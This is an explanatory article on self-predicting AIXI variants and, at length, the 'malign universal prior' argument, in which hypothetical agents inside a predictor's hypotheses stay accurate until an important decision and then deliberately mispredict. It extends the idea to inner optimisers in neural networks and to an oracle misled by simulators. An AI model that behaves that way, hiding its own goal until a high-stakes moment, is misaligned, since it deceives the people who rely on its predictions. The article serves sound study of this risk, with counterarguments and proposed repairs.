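A different repair has the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Self-AIXI, a 2023 design, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its prediction of its own behaviour after that. In the long run its estimates approach AIXI's, provided that the policies it considers include an optimal one. But Self-AIXI assumes that policy and environment are independent, so it cannot use what it learns about its own likely actions to predict another player's, and it makes the same mistake as AIXI when it plays against a copy of itself.

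Wyeth and Hutter drop this assumption in *joint AIXI*. They apply the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. Each action the agent takes or considers then counts as evidence about that program. If two machines have always made the same move, simple programs that produce both moves by one rule gain weight. Joint AIXI can then predict that a copy of itself will cooperate if it cooperates.

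The same feature can mislead the agent. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and the agent takes an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of sunny days. A sunny day is worth 1 without an umbrella and 0.8 with one, and a rainy day is worth 0 without and 0.6 with. If the agent hasn't looked outside, it should take the umbrella, for an average of 0.7 instead of 0.5. But if it treats its choice as evidence about the weather, leaving the umbrella at home raises the probability of sun to 90%. Leaving it then seems to be worth 0.9, and taking it only 0.62. Once the agent has seen the sky, its choice provides no further evidence about the weather, so it no longer makes this mistake.

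Joint AIXI may also have trouble learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider perhaps the simplest environment, which returns the agent's action as its percept. AIXI learns this rule quickly. Joint AIXI has to predict a single sequence of actions and percepts, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. For some sequences of actions, it never reliably assigns high probability to the repeated bit.

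Those sequences are uncomputable and chosen to cause trouble, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter allow for the worst case because joint AIXI's own actions, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its hypotheses. They also found a partial remedy, which is to divide the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, as Solomonoff did. The agent then learns every deterministic environment, but whether this also works in random environments is an open question.

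*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) applies self-prediction to groups of agents. Most of the best-known successes of multi-agent learning come from games of pure conflict or pure cooperation, but ordinary social life is neither. An agent in such a setting has to predict others who are predicting it. In this framework, agents form beliefs about their own future actions as well as everyone else's. Starting from a Solomonoff prior, they can reach mutually consistent predictions at every level of "I expect that you expect".

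Such an agent can reason that others run an algorithm like its own, which allows forms of cooperation that agents of the older kind cannot achieve. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it will cooperate if it assigns a high enough probability to the other player making the same choice as it does (above 5/6 with Yudkowsky's payoffs).

This comes closest to the Golden Law, but the ideal agents still need unlimited computing power. Their cooperation also depends on correlation, which they have to infer from limited evidence. An agent will cooperate with strangers who exploit it if its prior makes similar minds seem common, and will defect against its own copy if its prior makes them seem rare.

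## Whether hypotheses in the universal prior could manipulate its predictions

In the 2016 blog post "What does the universal prior actually look like?", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some programs in the universal prior contain intelligent beings, and that these beings could gain control of its predictions. Researchers call a prior with this weakness *malign*. The argument concerns only prediction, so it applies to Solomonoff's predictor as well as to AIXI.

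Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the idea with an invented programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Like Python, the language has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to type exec with its letters repeated, followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. The shortest program for a task can thus run through another system, losing any safety features of the outer language.

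A whole universe could be such a detour. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person's surroundings, and another simulates our universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. The second may be shorter, because the universal prior ignores running time and the beginning of the universe may be simpler to describe than a room. A third program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads its prediction from something they have written. The argument that such programs could take over has five premises:

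1. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want to influence people elsewhere who base important decisions on the universal prior.
3. They can work out what data those people have seen. They write the data, followed by a continuation of their choice, in a place where a short program would read it.
4. The programs that read from such places outweigh the straightforward program, which simulates our universe and reads the data directly.
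5. The beings predict correctly until an important decision depends on them, and then mispredict.

Nothing travels between the universes. The predictor takes every program into account, so whatever the beings write affects its predictions.

### Whether such beings exist and would bother

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose rules take about 4 bytes in a suitable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction about which cell to read and when, and puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The starting pattern is the least secure part of this estimate. People have found ten-cell patterns that grow forever, but growing forever is a long way from evolving intelligence. Xu's upper estimate is 1,000 bytes.

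Intelligent life might also appear so late that specifying when to start reading takes many bits, an obstacle Wyeth (2025) lists in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A commenter on Mikulik (2018), *Clarifying Consequentialists in the Solomonoff Prior*, suggested that the program could wait for a short signal in a fixed place, which would let the beings take as long as they liked. The straightforward program also needs a starting time, so only the difference in bits between the two matters.

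The beings' motive is harder to defend. Mikulik thinks that hardly anyone would use the exact universal prior, so there would be little reason to spend resources on manipulating it. Beings with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the argument needs only one sufficiently simple universe with an interest in a given decision. If a hundred equally simple universes competed, each could interfere with 1% probability and expect to win a hundredth of the resources.

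This assumes there is somebody to deceive. If the beings understand the argument, other civilisations probably do too, and so will not trust the prior. The plan then works only against a civilisation that has enormous computing power but has never thought of the danger.

### Predicting someone who uses the prior

Beings motivated to manipulate the prior's predictions also have to know what to write. In earlier accounts, they search other universes for people who use the prior. But no program can compute the prior, so beings in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses it exactly. nostalgebraist (2024) makes this the main objection in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* The beings can simulate people who use an approximation, but people who need answers in a reasonable time will choose one that favours fast programs. The beings' program is extremely slow,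 because it has to run a whole universe before it prints anything useful. It therefore has a large weight only in the exact prior, which the beings cannot compute.

The beings would also be simulating themselves, because the person they want to influence runs their program, and a simulation of that person contains a second copy of their universe. Suppose this copy runs a thousand times slower than the original. The beings will then not see the person read what the program prints at step T until step 1,000T, long after they had to decide what to print.

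One commenter replied that the beings could reason about the person without a full simulation, just as an expert who wants a government to prefer their advice to that of nine rivals doesn't need to clone the government. Steiner (2022), in *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It’s not a big deal*, gives a more precise answer for a universe that contains a device for consulting the exact prior. The beings can simulate that universe up to the first time somebody uses the device, because nothing uncomputable has happened yet. For later uses, they can prepare a continuation for every answer the device might give. A program that does this needs one extra bit for each bit of the answer, but so does every other program, because none can predict the device.

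Steiner's answer successfully defends the argument as applied to a device that nobody knows how to build. It supports the argument much less for practical approximations, where nostalgebraist's point about speed still holds.

### Counting the bits

Whether the beings' programs outweigh the straightforward one depends on their lengths. *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior* (interstice, 2020) estimates that our laws of physics take a few hundred bits to specify and that locating our data takes more than 10,000. The location has to include a position in space and time, a way of turning physical events into data, and our branch of the quantum multiverse. Suppose the laws take 300 bits and the location takes 10,000, for a total of 10,300.

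The beings' program doesn't need to contain our location, because the beings find it themselves. But if they divide their effort equally among N possible targets in our universe, each target gets only 1/N of the program's weight, which has the same effect as adding log₂ N bits to its length. Suppose their own laws take 300 bits, the place to read from and their decision to interfere take 100, and singling out our universe takes another 300. The total is then 700 + log₂ N bits.

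| Share of possible locations worth targeting | log₂ N | Beings' program | Straightforward program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single one | 0 | 700 | 10,300 |
| One in a quadrillion | 9,950 | 10,650 | 10,300 |
| All of them | 10,000 | 10,700 | 10,300 |

With these figures, the beings win only if fewer than one location in 2⁴⁰⁰ is worth targeting. This condition is easier to meet than it looks, because most places data could come from are inside stars, in dust clouds or in empty space. The beings can ignore these places, while the straightforward program has to use bits to exclude them.

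Steiner expected the straightforward program to win and was surprised to find that the outcome depends on how many people use the prior. If somebody uses it only once in our universe, the beings need hardly any bits to find that person, and the prediction is untrustworthy. If everyone like us uses it, most uses are safe, but an unusually important one, such as the first, may still be easy to single out.

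The number of bits needed to specify the location is uncertain. A commenter on Steiner's post counted about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest units of volume in the observable universe and 10⁶² of the smallest units of time. Choosing one of each takes only about 820 bits. Steiner replied that this leaves out the quantum branches. If 820 were right, the beings would have to save nearly half of those bits to win.

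The beings may gain a little more from the choice of reference machine, because they care only about people whose machine gives the beings' universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, so ignoring the rest saves 20 to 30 bits. Ignoring unimportant decisions saves another 10 if one decision in a thousand is important. At first interstice thought the saving from the machine would cancel out, because it would take as many bits to explain why the beings cared about that machine. Christiano persuaded interstice otherwise by arguing that the weight of our world on that machine counts equally for both programs, whereas only the straightforward one needs extra bits to find a person who uses it.

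These 30 to 40 bits wouldn't offset the 128 bits needed for even Xu's smallest universe. The argument therefore depends mainly on the much larger saving from ignoring places without life, which nobody has calculated. Xu also points out that the data behind any important decision would contain perhaps a megabyte of information about the situation, far more than the 1,000 bytes for a universe. A description of beings with an interest in our decision could easily fit within that megabyte, but this doesn't show that it would be shorter than the straightforward description.

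In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Dai makes the argument without an exotic universe. He supposes that both universes have the same laws and differ only in how they started, so the laws cancel out of the comparison. If an advanced civilisation then runs a trillion simulations of our world, each about as easy to locate as the original, together they outweigh the original by about 40 bits. Wyeth doubts that a trillion simulations count for a trillion times as much as one. If a program has to describe the simulations as a group and then select one, the selection takes 40 bits and cancels the gain.

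### What the error bound allows

Xu argues that the beings' program contains no extra instruction for switching from accurate to false predictions. The beings decide to be accurate at first because it serves their purpose, and they decide later when to stop. Xu is responding to the objection that such a program seems to need an extra instruction for the switch, so programs that stay accurate should outweigh it.

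Solomonoff's theorem limits how many errors the beings can cause, but not when they cause them. Suppose there is no randomness, and the beings' programs together start with 2⁸⁰ times the weight of the true one. Since each wrong guess at least halves the remaining weight, the beings can cause at most about 80 wrong guesses. That is very few in a lifetime of predictions, but even one could do serious harm if a decision to start a war depended on it. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant argued that the error bound makes a computable version of the predictor safe. Another replied that hidden agents could stay well within the bound by choosing when to cause errors, and offered perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of why they couldn't.

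The bound doesn't cover predictions about actions an agent rejects, so if the beings falsely predict disaster after the best action, the agent avoids that action and never learns that the prediction was false.

Wyeth gives a reason to expect the danger to fade. The beings' programs need a short description of the moment when they interfere, and few moments have one. Fewer than 2,048 moments, for example, can be described in ten bits or fewer. As time passes without interference, the predictor should therefore learn that it is not in a world where interference happens. But Wyeth adds that the fear of interference could last for many years and would be greatest around important decisions.

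### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to penalise slow programs. The *speed prior* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This penalty is mild. A program that runs for 10⁶⁰ steps is penalised by about 200 bits, but the straightforward program also simulates a universe and receives a similar penalty. If the beings' program takes a thousand times longer, its penalty is only 10 bits larger. A strict time limit would exclude both and leave only programs that predict by short cuts. Even these might not be safe. According to Xu, Evan Hubinger has argued that a fast program may work by searching for another program, and that requiring the second program to be fast can make the search slower overall. A prior that favours speed could therefore still select a program that finds and runs a slower one with aims of its own.

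Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, using very detailed historical records. Beings who couldn't reproduce those records wouldn't know which machine to target, so they would lose their 20 to 30 bit advantage but keep the larger one from ignoring lifeless places.

A more basic repair would address AIXI's separation from its world. Wyeth had dismissed the argument, reasoning that if a good predictor believes it is in a simulation, people should take that belief seriously too. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its hypotheses must therefore account for why its data come from a robot's camera and not from the middle of a star, and a hypothesis in which beings simulate only decision makers offers a simple explanation. A prior that already assumed the predictor was a reasoning machine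 would not need that explanation. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. His April 2025 post is the newest of the ten listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026.

### From an ideal predictor to trained models

Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, since training also favours some ways of fitting the data over others. The concern is that training could produce an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal and predicts well only while doing so serves that goal. The point about timing also applies, because a low average error in training does not rule out a rare failure on an important input.

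The bit counts do not carry over to a network of fixed size, because they depend on programs that can run with no time limit, and Steiner points out that such a network cannot simulate another universe. The reason for expecting agents also differs. They evolve in the universal prior because a program has the computing power to run an entire world, whereas they would arise in a network because pursuing goals is a useful way to solve problems. Steiner therefore thinks studying one case reveals little about the other.

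A long review under Xu's post disagrees, arguing that a system needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of its own percepts, and enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations would run simulations. The system doesn't have to run another universe itself. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, makes a similar argument without Solomonoff induction. In the example, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether humanity's president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute, run by beings who favour the aliens and will show it an approving president if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, although war would turn out better in the real world.

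Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much the decision matters there. Suppose the oracle gives the simulation a probability of 99.9%, and a good decision is worth 1 in the simulation and a billion in the real world. Giving in is worth about 1, and refusing is worth 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or a million. The remedy depends on estimating these stakes correctly, and simulators with vast resources could raise the stakes in the simulation by promising a large reward.

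Matolcsi accepts that none of this is likely to matter in the near future. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post doubted that the argument applies to current methods, because it needs a system that has a separate part for estimating which universe it is in and that acts on the estimate without checking whether someone benefits from its believing it. The commenter thought that a language model trained further by reinforcement learning was unlikely to reason so naively.
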